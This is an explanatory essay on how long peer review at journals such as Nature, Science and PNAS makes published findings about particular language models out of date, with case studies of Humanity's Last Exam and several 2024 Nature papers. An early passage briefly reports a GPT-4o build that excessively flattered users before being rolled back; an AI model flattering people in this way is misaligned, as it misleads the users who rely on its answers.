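# How slow journal review makes findings about specific AI models out of date

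## How does journal review work, and why do language models outpace it?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it is given. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models, and researchers in many fields study how these models reason, answer medical questions or treat different groups of people. Some of this research appears in general-science journals such as Nature, Science and the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS). Their editors send a paper to outside experts before publishing it, and the whole process commonly takes six months to a year. Developers release new models every few months, so even a sound, carefully reviewed study can describe models that most users have stopped using. This happened with several language model papers that Nature published in 2024.

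A study's model age at publication measures the size of the problem for that study. It is the time from the release of the newest model the study tested to the day the study appeared. Calculating it requires knowing which model the researchers tested, which is harder to establish than it sounds.

### What a model's name covers

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. The weights largely determine how the model behaves, so changing them creates a new version, even if the name stays the same. A model family is a line of models that one developer sells under one name, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 3, which includes Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Frontier models are the most capable ones publicly available on a given date.

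A model's family name is too imprecise for scientific purposes. Researchers need a snapshot, a fixed and dated build that others can name exactly and test again for as long as the developer serves it. Naming practices vary. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), a public ranking of models on a difficult test, lists one model with a build number (Gemini-1.5-Flash-002), one with a date (Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, December 2024) and others, such as Claude 3 Opus, with neither.

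The omission matters because the system behind a name can change. OpenAI released several snapshots of GPT-4o during 2024, all under that name. In April 2025 it updated the GPT-4o in ChatGPT, found that the new build flattered users excessively, and went back to an earlier build within days. Someone who tested "GPT-4o" on the ChatGPT website that month may have tested either build. ChatGPT is also a product that adds standing instructions, web search and other tools to a model, and OpenAI can change any of these without changing the name. If researchers report only that they "asked ChatGPT", readers cannot work out which system answered.

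A model is superseded once its developer releases a successor. Superseded models often stay available for a year or more, so outsiders can still check old results against them. A model is withdrawn when its developer stops serving it, and outsiders can then no longer rerun the test. Anthropic, for example, stopped serving Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its own platform in October 2025, about sixteen months after releasing it. Models with public weights, such as DeepSeek-R1, are a partial exception, since anyone who has kept a copy can still run it.

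### From submission to publication

In peer review, other experts in a paper's field, called referees, assess the paper before a journal's editors decide whether to publish it. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026) describe the usual process in *Which Review Aspect Has a Greater Impact on the Duration of Open Peer Review*. An editor screens the manuscript, then several referees comment on it and recommend acceptance, rejection or changes. The authors revise the paper and answer each referee, and the referees read it again, until the editor can decide. Each cycle of reports, changes and a new editorial decision is called a revision round. Zhou and colleagues measure the duration of review from submission to acceptance, so it includes the time the authors spend revising.

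Journals reject most manuscripts at the screening stage. *Five years of submissions to Science and Science Advances*, from the University of Vermont's Science and Humanity Lab, tracks the 68,047 manuscripts that Science received between 2015 and 2019. Editors rejected 20,755 immediately and sent the other 47,292 to the Board of Reviewing Editors, several hundred outside scientists who read a paper quickly and score it. Only 11,845 reached full peer review, and Science accepted 4,181, or 6% of submissions. The journal article behind these figures, *Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals* (Zhang, LaBerge and colleagues, 2026), reports that final decisions correlated strongly with the referees' advice.

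Staff editors screen papers at Nature, which has no outside board. At PNAS, a member of the National Academy of Sciences reads the paper first and can decline it. If the member doesn't decline it, a second editor who works in the field takes over and recruits at least two referees.

*Nature Review Time*, a guide from Manusights, a company that sells manuscript checks to authors, reports that Nature's median time to a first editorial decision was 8 days in 2025. The guide draws on speed figures that the journals publish about themselves. At this first decision, editors only choose whether to send a paper to referees, and they reject most papers. The median therefore mostly reflects how fast editors reject papers and has almost no bearing on how long an accepted paper takes.

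Refereeing need not be slow. Nature asks for reports within about two weeks, though an editor may have to send several invitations before two or three experts agree. Authors who described their experience on the website SciRev reported that the first round at Nature took two months on average, and that papers went through about 1.6 rounds. Revision seems to take longer than refereeing. The same authors reported about four months of total handling for accepted papers, while Nature's own median from submission to acceptance is 321 days. If "handling" excludes the time authors spend revising, as the word suggests, then revision takes up more than half of the wait. Manusights also calls revision the largest part of it. The SciRev figures come from only 90 volunteers, however, and their papers do not all date from 2025.

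Zhou and colleagues found only a weak correlation between harsher referee reports and longer reviews in 41,373 peer review files from Nature Communications between 2016 and 2020. These files contain the referee reports and author replies that a journal publishes with an accepted paper. They scored each file by subtracting the number of negative remarks from the number of positive ones and dividing by the total, then compared the scores with the number of days to acceptance. They also cite a study by Liang and colleagues (2022) of 778,345 papers, mostly biomedical, in which more novel articles took longer to process. If that pattern holds for AI research, the studies most likely to interest a general-science journal are also among those most likely to be delayed.

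After accepting a paper, the journal copy-edits and typesets it, prepares proofs and schedules publication. This stage adds no evidence, but Manusights' *Science Journal Review Time* reports that it takes a median of 62 days at Science. The Royal Society's *Publishing times* reports median times from final decision to online publication of 32 to 70 days in 2025 across the six journals it covers.

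The table gives times for 2025, counted from submission unless otherwise noted. The PNAS row comes from Manusights' *PNAS Review Time*. The other rows give medians, and a dash means these sources give no figure from the journal for that stage.

| Journal | First decision | First decision after review | Acceptance | Online publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | 8 days | – | 321 days | – |
| Science | 8 days | 64 days | 184 days | 62 days after acceptance |
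| PNAS | 10 days | 45 days | – | 6.5 months |
| Nature Communications | 9 days | – | 242 days | – |
| Nature Methods | 10 days | – | 276 days | – |
| Proceedings B (Royal Society) | 16 days | – | – | 217 days |

An accepted paper at Nature spends about four and a half months longer under review than one at Science, although editors at both journals give their first answer in 8 days. PNAS has become slower. In April 2020, it reported an average of 5.5 months from submission to online publication, including 27 days after acceptance. Smaller journals can be quicker. *About our Numbers*, a page from Harvard's HKS Misinformation Review, lists 2024 medians of 124 days to acceptance and another 32 to publication.

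Much machine learning research goes to conferences instead of journals, and conferences review full papers on a fixed schedule. NeurIPS, one of the largest, closed submissions for its 2025 meeting on 15 May and announced decisions on 18 September, 126 days later. Authors get a short period to answer the referees, and then the committee accepts or rejects the paper. There is no open-ended revision, so papers aren't held up for half a year by new experiments. But a team that finishes just after the deadline has to wait for the next conference.

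A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before, or without, journal review. It usually appears within days, but nobody has refereed it at that point, and journal review may take most of a year.

### One paper's timeline: Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark, a standard test on which researchers compare models. It has 2,500 questions at the limit of expert knowledge, on subjects that range from Biblical Hebrew syllables to hummingbird anatomy. Two American organisations, the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, built it with questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. The organisers wanted questions that models could not answer, so they first put each one to several frontier models and passed it on to human reviewers only if the models failed. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions went to human review.

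*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark of the same name in a January 2025 preprint. In *Could you pass 'Humanity's Last Exam'?*, the technology site TechRadar reported launch scores of 3.3% for GPT-4o, 3.8% for Grok-2, 4.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 6.2% for an unspecified Gemini model, and 9.1% for OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek-R1, which cannot read images, took only the text questions.

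Nature received the paper on 7 May 2025, accepted it on 25 November and published it online on 28 January 2026. Review took 202 days and production another 64. The review was quick for Nature, whose median time to acceptance is about four months longer. NeurIPS would have been quicker still, since its submission deadline was eight days after Nature received the paper and it announced decisions 68 days before Nature accepted it.

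The printed version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by Scale AI, the Center for AI Safety and a consortium of the people who wrote the questions, has a table of eight models. Five remain from the launch: GPT-4o at 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro at 4.6%, o1 at 8.0% and, on the text questions, DeepSeek-R1 at 8.5%. Grok-2 was dropped. Corrections to the question set are a likely cause of the small declines since January, which do not mean that the models got worse. The two organisations had run a bounty programme for reports of faulty questions until 21 March 2025. The declines for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 are also no larger than the printed margins of error.

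The other three models appear under the heading "Post-release models". Claude 4 Sonnet scored 7.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 21.6% and GPT-5 25.3%. Anthropic released Claude 4 Sonnet on 22 May 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, both after Nature had received the paper, so the authors must have tested those two while it was under review. Rerunning all or part of a study on a newer model after the original test is a refresh, and it can lengthen a paper's revision.

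The best score thus roughly tripled, from 8% for the launch models to 25% for the printed ones. The margins of error are below two points, far too small to explain the rise, but some of it may not be progress. The organisers picked questions because models of the earlier generation failed them, which pushed that generation's scores down. They list the later models separately because the developers had access to the public questions. A later release date also doesn't guarantee a better score, as Claude 4 Sonnet's result shows.

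The refresh also changed what Phan and colleagues could claim. They had asked each model to state its confidence in every answer, and measured how far that confidence departed from the model's actual accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right half the time when it states 50% confidence. In a later revision of the preprint, they reported calibration errors above 70% across all the models. In the Nature version, they changed this to "most models" and reported an error of 50% for GPT-5. Adding a single new model was enough to narrow a class-level claim, which is a conclusion about language models in general drawn from tests of particular ones.

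With these dates it is possible to take model age at publication apart. It is a sum of four periods:

model age at publication = age at testing + writing time + review + production

Age at testing is the time from the newest model's release to the test, and writing time is the time from the test to submission. When the study launched, its newest model was DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. Nature received the paper 107 days later. The preprint came out before the end of January, so testing and the first write-up took at most 11 of those days, and at least 96 passed between the preprint and submission. The search for faulty questions continued until late March. Review then took 202 days and production 64, which brought the total to 373 days. Review made up a little over half of the total, production about a sixth, and the time before submission the rest.

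The launch scores went out of date during that early stretch. On Scale AI's text-only ranking of 1 April 2025, five weeks before Nature received the paper, the leading model scored 18.57% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.57%.

The newest model in the published study is GPT-5, which OpenAI released 110 days before Nature accepted the paper. Production time brought the model's age to 174 days, less than half of 373 days. The refresh helped a good deal, but GPT-5 was already superseded at acceptance, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 thirteen days earlier, on 12 November 2025.

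### Does review take "a year or more"?

Measured from submission to acceptance, the median review time is under a year at every journal in the table, although critics of slow publication often say that review takes a year or more. Nature has the longest median, at ten and a half months, while the median at Science is six months. Half of papers take longer than the median, so many at Nature must take more than a year, though most are accepted sooner.

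Counting to publication instead brings Nature to about a year. Manusights estimates two to four weeks for Nature's production, without naming a source for the estimate, and Humanity's Last Exam took 64 days. Added to the 321-day median, these give a range of roughly eleven to thirteen months. For Science the same sum is about eight months, and PNAS reports 6.5. (Medians of separate stages do not strictly add up, so these totals are approximate.)

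The statement is much more accurate when time is counted from the model's release. Without the refresh, the models in Humanity's Last Exam would have been just over a year old at publication, even after a fairly fast review. If the review had taken Nature's median of 321 days and nothing else had changed, they would have been 492 days old, or sixteen months. Someone who says "a year or more" and means this interval may well be right about the models' age but wrong to attribute all of it to the referees.

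None of these figures includes the time a paper spent at journals that rejected it. Of the 11,845 papers that Science sent to referees between 2015 and 2019, it rejected 7,664 after review. Authors who then submit elsewhere start again with new editors and often new referees, and the published article normally shows only the date the final journal received it. That journal's median therefore excludes the months the paper spent at Science, although the models in the study are older by that many months.

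## What happened with the language model papers Nature published in 2024?

Nature published four studies of language models between June and September 2024. In each one, the newest model studied was more than eight months old when the paper appeared. The models' age matters much more to the conclusions of some of these studies than others.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, presented a method for spotting one kind of false answer. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied a training process in which each model learns from text that an earlier model produced. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, looked for a bias against speakers of African American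 English. Lexin Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) reported a trend and put it in their title, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. (This is a different team from the Zhou and colleagues who measured review times.)

| Paper | Newest model studied | Received | Accepted | Published online | Model age at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Mistral 7B (September 2023) | – | – | 19 June 2024 | 9 months |
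| Shumailov and colleagues | OPT-125m (May 2022) | 20 October 2023 | 14 May 2024 | 24 July 2024 | 27 months |
| Hofmann and colleagues | GPT-4, June 2023 snapshot | – | 19 July 2024 | 28 August 2024 | 14 months |
| Lexin Zhou and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat (July 2023) | June 2023 | – | 25 September 2024 | 14 months |

A dash means the date is not in these sources. The June 2023 date comes from Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist at the Autonomous University of Madrid, who commented on the paper in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024).

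In the meantime, developers released GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023), Gemini 1.0 (December), Claude 3 (March 2024), Llama 3 (April) and GPT-4o (May), all before the first of the four papers appeared. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out on 20 June, one day after the paper on hallucinations. Llama 3.1 405B followed on 23 July, one day before the paper on model collapse. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September, thirteen days before the paper on reliability.

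OPT-125m was already 17 months old when the model collapse paper was submitted. Nature then took 207 days to accept the paper and another 71 to publish it, much the same as for Humanity's Last Exam. The journal therefore accounts for only about nine of the 27 months between the model's release and the paper's publication.

### Semantic entropy: a detection method

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently, which people usually call hallucination. Farquhar and colleagues study one type, confabulation, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. A model that confabulates may answer differently when asked the same question again. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D.

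The method measures how much the meaning of the answers varies. The researchers sample ten answers to the same question. Another language model then compares the answers and groups two of them together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Finally, the researchers calculate the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a set of outcomes is:

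semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that an answer belongs to group c, and the sum runs over all the groups. If a developer keeps the model's probabilities secret, the share of the ten answers in each group can be used as an estimate of p(c). Ten answers that all named G12C would give a semantic entropy of 0. Seven for G12C and three for G12D would give 0.61, and ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30. A high value suggests the model may be confabulating.

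Farquhar and colleagues tried this on six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with five sets of questions ranging from trivia to arithmetic word problems. They scored each detection method by the probability that it would rate a random correct answer as more trustworthy than a random wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, and the three methods they compared it with scored between 0.687 and 0.698. They also had the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and checked 150 of its claims by hand. Semantic entropy did better there too, although another method, P(True), was slightly ahead when the fifth of the claims that each method rated most doubtful was excluded.

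Little of this depends on the age of the models. The method needs only a model that can answer the same question several times, and its score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across all three model families and from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Its lead over other methods is less certain to last, because P(True), in which a model judges its own answer, improved as models got larger. The paper suggests that P(True) could become more competitive with very capable models.

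The share of errors that semantic entropy can catch may also change. Farquhar and colleagues describe confabulations as a large source of error "at present". In a University of Oxford press release (2024), Farquhar warned that the method misses mistakes a model makes consistently. If newer models confabulate less but keep their consistent errors, the method will catch a smaller share of all errors, even if it works exactly as described. Several of the question sets come with passages that contain the answers, but the authors left these out to make the tests harder, because the latest models already made too few mistakes with them to study.

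One detail went out of date before publication. OpenAI did not reveal GPT-4's output probabilities when the team ran its experiments, so the team needed the version that counts answers. OpenAI had started to provide the probabilities by the time the paper came out, as the team notes in the paper. The counting version worked about as well, so the change did not affect the conclusions.

No named critic appears to have objected to the age of these models. *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy* (2025) later supported the method, concluding that semantic entropy could flag unreliable answers for clinicians to check. It also found that the counting version again performed similarly.

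### Model collapse: a training process

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, and models now write some of that text. Shumailov and colleagues found that when each generation of models learns from the output of the one before, the models gradually lose the rare parts of the original data and eventually produce text with little resemblance to it. They call this model collapse.

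Simple probability explains the first stage. Suppose a rare phrase makes up one in every thousand items, and each new model learns from a sample of a thousand items that its predecessor generated. About 37% of such samples will not contain the phrase. A model that learns from one of those samples cannot pass the phrase on, so the loss is permanent. Shumailov and colleagues also proved that the spread of a bell-shaped distribution shrinks towards zero over successive generations if each generation estimates the average and the spread from a fixed number of its predecessor's outputs.

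The researchers used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million weights. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it generate an artificial dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that, and repeated the process. They tracked perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. Training on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations saw no original data, it rose by 20 to 28 points. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, performance fell only slightly.

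OPT-125m was superseded well before Nature received the paper, but this matters less than it might seem. The proofs do not involve any particular model. The experiment shows the same process in a real language model, and anyone can still repeat it because the weights are public. A model with 125 million weights may not be a good guide to one thousands of times larger, but the same would be true of a small model released in 2024. According to the paper, the researchers could easily have run larger experiments but decided against them because of the energy cost.

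The result depends far more on what goes into the training data. In the collapse paper's theoretical cases, each generation learns only from the one before it, while a real developer can keep old human-written text and filter new material. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of keeping old data in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, posted three months before Nature published the collapse paper. When they added each generation's output to the original data instead of replacing that data, the models did not collapse. By contrast, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, states that collapse persists in larger models and that even small amounts of generated text can cause it, but it relies on other papers for this and does not test it.

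Models have become much more capable since 2024, even though the web contains more generated text than before. This counts against reading Shumailov and colleagues' title as a forecast for AI models in general, but it does not refute their warning, which was about *indiscriminate* use of such text. Here too, no named critic seems to have complained that the model studied was old.

### Dialect prejudice: a bias

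Hofmann and colleagues tested whether language models judge people by their dialect. They adapted a technique from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear the same content in two dialects and rate the speakers. They gave a model a tweet in African American English, such as one that begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its equivalent in standard American English, then had it predict what each writer was like. The prompts never mentioned race, so any difference between the paired predictions must come from the dialect. The team used 2,019 pairs. They also used thousands of unpaired tweets, because people who speak different dialects often write about different things too.

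The models associated African American English with words such as "lazy" and "stupid", and with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they chose conviction 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the prompt said the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. But when the researchers asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions.

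The study tested twelve models, ten of which were versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, all from 2019. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been trained with human feedback, which is how developers turn a text predictor into something like ChatGPT. In this training, people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they prefer. So the evidence about the kind of model most people used came from two systems, the newer of which was fourteen months old.

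Hofmann and colleagues' finding that these twelve models showed the bias will remain true, but their claim that current ways of reducing bias do not remove it can go out of date. They tested one of these methods, training on human feedback, by comparing GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5, which did. Feedback made the openly expressed stereotypes much more favourable, raising the average rating from 0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. The hidden stereotypes hardly changed, from −1.15 to −1.03, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers point out that the common datasets for this training contained no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. A developer who added such examples might get a different result, but confirming that would take a new test.

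*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* used text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 build that OpenAI withdrew in January 2024 along with the original GPT-3 models. When Nature accepted the paper in July, outsiders could no longer repeat its comparison, although the GPT-4 snapshot it used was still available.

No named critic of this paper seems to have raised the age of the models either. Later studies have found similar bias against other dialects. According to the University of Hamburg's *How Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, models systematically disadvantaged people who wrote in a German dialect, for example by giving them lower-paid jobs in short everyday scenarios. The German broadcaster DW describes a 2024 study by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, which found that stereotyping was 18% worse and demeaning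 content 25% worse in ChatGPT's replies to varieties such as Indian, Irish and Nigerian English than in its replies to American and British English. DW does not specify which version of ChatGPT the researchers tested. These results make it less likely that the bias was a quirk of a few old models. But neither study repeated the original study on newer models, so they cannot show whether prejudice against African American English has grown or shrunk since GPT-4.

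### Larger and less reliable: a trend

The study by Lexin Zhou and colleagues is the most vulnerable of the four to going out of date, because its title describes how models are changing. The researchers asked whether making models larger, and training them to follow instructions, also makes them more reliable for users. They call models without instruction training "raw" and those with it "shaped-up".

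"Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable" tested 32 models: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's Llama and twelve from BLOOM, an open project by an international group of researchers. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information such as dates. The paper also included a study with human participants to compare the models' errors with what people find difficult and to see how well people notice wrong answers.

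They sorted the models' answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, where avoidant means that the model declined or failed to give a real answer. This is how a model can become more accurate and less reliable at once. Suppose an older model gets 40 of 100 questions right, avoids 40 and gets 20 wrong, while a newer one gets 65 right, avoids 2 and gets 33 wrong. The newer model is clearly more accurate, but it leaves its user with 33 false answers to catch instead of 20. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

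Zhou and colleagues examined reliability in three ways:

- **Difficulty concordance** is how well a model's errors line up with what people find hard. If a model fails only on hard tasks, people know when to check its work. The team found that models did make more mistakes on harder tasks, but were not fully accurate even on easy ones. In AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a press release about the study, Yael Moros Daval, one of the authors, says that this leaves no "safe zone" in which users can trust a model completely. Newer models had improved mainly on hard tasks, which made the mismatch worse.
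- **Task avoidance** is how often a model declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. Newer models avoided far fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. Unlike people, they did not become more likely to decline as the questions got harder.
- **Prompt stability** is whether a model gives equally good answers when the same question is worded differently. Shaped-up models were more stable overall, but some problems remained. A wording that worked well on hard tasks could still produce wrong answers on easy ones.

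The human participants did not make up for these weaknesses. They often accepted wrong answers to questions they recognised as difficult, even though they could say they were not sure.

So "less reliable" in the title refers to difficulty concordance and avoidance. Shaped-up models did better on accuracy and prompt stability. *SCIRIGOR* (2026), which uses the study as a test case for scientific analysis, reanalyzes its published tables and describes the same mix of better and worse results. It compares raw and shaped-up models within each family, then weights the three families equally so that BLOOM, which has the most models, does not dominate. This is a useful check on the original analysis, but it uses the same 32 models and so provides no evidence about newer ones.

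#### What the critics said

This is the only one of the four papers for which named experts complained about old models. Science Media Centre Spain published four reactions on the day it appeared. Haya objected most directly, regretting that Nature had taken more than a year to publish the paper and arguing that journals should adjust their review times to the pace of the technology. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, who leads a research group on AI and data at the Open University of Catalonia, praised the study but called the absence of o1 "yet another example of how scientific results can be out of date". He noted that o1 had been available for only two weeks, so even a very fast journal would have missed it.

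Josep Curto, who teaches at the same university, also listed the missing models as a limitation. He added that new models appear every week, so it is hard to do such a study without settling on a list at some point. Teodoro Calonge, a computer scientist at the University of Valladolid, did not mention the models' age and said the results confirmed what he already suspected.

Haya also thought it reasonable to extend the paper's conclusions to GPT-4o and Llama 3, because their developers had built them in much the same way as earlier models. But o1 was different, since OpenAI had trained it to work through a problem in steps before answering. When Haya gave o1-preview some of the paper's example prompts, it did much better on problems that GPT-4 had failed.

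His distinction seems right to me in only some cases, because a shared training method makes similar results likely but doesn't guarantee them.

Haya's own test is also weaker than it looks, because he used prompts on which GPT-4 had failed. Almost any other model would beat GPT-4 on those prompts, even one that was no better overall. The launch scores for Humanity's Last Exam had the same problem.

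Slow refereeing was only part of the delay, because the team also ran new tests during review. Meta released Llama 2 Chat on 18 July 2023, after Nature had received the paper, so the team must have added it during review. Some of the data come from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions first released in November 2023, according to *llm-reliability*, the Ecosyste.ms catalogue entry for the study's code. The team was therefore still running new tests at least five months after submission, when GPT-4 Turbo was already available. Adding GPT-4 Turbo would have meant testing it in every domain and grading all its answers.

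Press coverage made the problem worse. Science Media Centre Spain wrote in its summary that reliability had declined in "the most recent models, such as GPT-4", although GPT-4 was eighteen months old by then.

#### The authors' reply

Zhou and colleagues expected the objection. They published a document with dozens of examples from four models they had not been able to include: o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They concluded that all three problems persisted.

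The o1-preview model unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence", but it turned "myyum" into "mummy", which has one m too many, instead of "yummy". On some very hard questions, the o1 models worked for more than 100 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of saying they couldn't solve the problem.

The authors call these examples anecdotal, and they are much weaker evidence than the original study. For difficulty concordance, the examples are pairs of tasks in which a model solved the harder one and failed the easier one. They show that such pairs exist, but not how common they are. A model that fails one easy anagram in a thousand could supply an example, as could a model that fails one in three. The examples of missing avoidance, in which a model answers wrongly instead of declining, come only from tasks that the models got wrong among the hardest 1% in each domain.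 They cannot show how often a model declines to answer, or whether it does so more often than GPT-4 did.

The examples of prompt sensitivity also cannot separate the effect of wording from chance. Each pairs one wording that led to a correct answer with another that led to a wrong one, but a model may give different answers to the same wording, as Farquhar and colleagues showed. The study behind these examples limited this problem for Llama by using a setting that removes most of the randomness. It ran the other three models through their public chat websites, where users cannot control that setting or choose a fixed version of the model.

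Moros Daval's statement that there is no safe zone needs only a few failures on easy tasks to support it, and the document provides them for all four models. Supporting the trend claimed in the paper's title would require error and avoidance rates for the new models on the same questions. These failures are also compatible with the improvement Haya described, because a model can make far fewer mistakes on easy tasks than GPT-4 and still make some.

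Later evidence on prompt stability is consistent with this, although it comes from a different kind of task. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that requires success on ten closely related versions of an instruction. On instructions about word count, GPT-5 scored 96% on the ordinary measure and 88% on the stricter one, while Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, scored 83.1% and 40%. The problem remained two years after Zhou and colleagues ran their tests, but its size varied greatly between models.

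The original study can still be updated with newer models. OpenAI has withdrawn the GPT-3 models at the start of the trend, but Zhou and colleagues published their questions and the models' graded answers, so anyone can give a new model the same tasks and compare the results. The researchers encrypted the question files to keep them out of future training data, so a newer model is less likely to do well simply because it has already seen the answers.

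## What happens when a paper under review has to add newer models?

Lexin Zhou and colleagues added Llama 2 Chat to their study while Nature was reviewing it, but critics still complained about missing models on the day it appeared. Other teams have had a similar experience, in which referees ask for more models and developers release new ones during the months it takes to test them.

### Why referees ask, and what it costs

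A referee who reads a study of two models has to judge whether the result would hold for a third, which is a fair question, especially if the title makes a claim about a whole class of models. Referees may ask for more models for different reasons. Testing a newer model shows whether the result still holds after recent progress, and testing another developer's model shows whether it is specific to one family. A model with public weights may do little for either purpose, but other researchers can still run it after closed models, which only their developers can run, are no longer available.

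How much work a newer model adds depends mostly on how the answers are scored. Testing one more model may take a day if a program can mark the answers, but if experts have to read them, the authors must recruit those experts again. New questions add more work, because a study that compares models with people then needs people to answer them too.

Closed models add another problem, because the instructions and tools that a chat website gives a model can change when the model does. A team that tests one model in March and its successor in October may therefore be comparing different instructions and tools as well as different models. Even versions with the same name can differ widely. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, cite a test of recognising prime numbers in which the results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted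 by up to 60% from their March 2023 versions to their June ones.

If a referee asks for a new task, the authors can't run it on models that developers have withdrawn. Hofmann and colleagues, for example, could not have run a new dialect task on text-davinci-003 during the last six months of their review.

### What the peer review files show

Readers can follow some of these exchanges in the peer review files. Springer Nature announced in *Transparent peer review (TPR) now standard for all newly submitted research papers* (2025) that Nature would publish the file for every research paper submitted from 16 June 2025 and later accepted. Referees stay anonymous unless they choose otherwise. From 2020 until then, authors could choose whether to publish the file. That rule applies to the paper on Humanity's Last Exam, which Nature received in May 2025. Nature Communications has published the files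 for all direct submissions since 2022.

Even under the new policy, a paper that failed because its authors could not add a newer model leaves no public record. The two files below are examples from Nature-family journals, and they can't show how often referees ask for newer models.

#### Theory of mind: an open model joins GPT-4

James Strachan, Cristina Becchio and colleagues compared GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with people on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe or intend. The tests included stories about false beliefs, irony and social blunders. In October 2023, the editor at Nature Human Behaviour asked them to repeat the analysis on an open model such as Llama 2 and to resubmit within two months if possible (*Peer Review Information*, 2024).

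The request to add Llama 2 came from a referee who worried that nobody could repeat tests on ChatGPT, a closed product that keeps changing. The referee conceded that Llama 2 was not among the top performers and would not make the result much more general. A second referee wanted a broader comparison, to separate the effects of model size, training and human feedback.

The researchers added three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, and the largest produced nearly the reverse of GPT-4's results. It did worse than people on irony, hints and a set of stories about misunderstandings and deception, but better than people on social blunders, the one test GPT-4 had failed. To find out why, the researchers wrote new versions of the blunder stories, including some in which the speaker clearly knew the awkward fact. The GPT models changed their answers to fit the story, as people did. Llama 2 did not distinguish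 stories in which the speaker knew from stories that gave no clue, so its high score probably came from a habit of answering that the speaker didn't know.

The second referee had also asked for harder false-belief stories. The authors tested 15 of them on the models and on 750 new human participants, 50 for each story. GPT-4 did poorly, but people also failed half the stories. Without the human data, the authors could easily have mistaken a confusing question for a weakness of the models.

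Their conclusion about GPT-4 still held after these changes, but the title changed from "Testing Theory of Mind in GPT Models and Humans" to "Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans". Adding one model family made the title broader, even though that family behaved differently from the GPT models.

The second referee still opposed publication, calling the study "a temporary snapshot" and citing tests of theory of mind that other researchers had published since the original submission. Adding Llama 2 could hardly have resolved that objection. Llama 2 came out four months after GPT-4 but was less capable, so it lowered the study's model age without bringing the study closer to the frontier. The editor decided to proceed with the paper in February 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo was three months old.

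#### Clinical tools: every general-purpose model changes

Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues added newer models to their study for Nature Medicine, although neither referee had asked for them in the first round. They had originally compared GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two AI tools made for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general-purpose models did better on 1,000 public test questions. According to the *Peer Review File* (2026), one referee objected that OpenAI had built part of the test, that an OpenAI model had graded the answers and that an OpenAI model was among the winners. The editor asked the team to add blinded ratings by clinicians and to address contamination, the risk that the public questions were in the models' training data.

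Twelve doctors rated answers to 100 questions that clinicians had put to a hospital's private GPT system during routine care. The doctors did not know which of six systems had written each answer, and three of them rated each one, for a total of 1,800 ratings. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 replaced the three general-purpose models tested earlier. They averaged between 3.52 and 3.62 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.24 for OpenEvidence and 3.17 for UpToDate.

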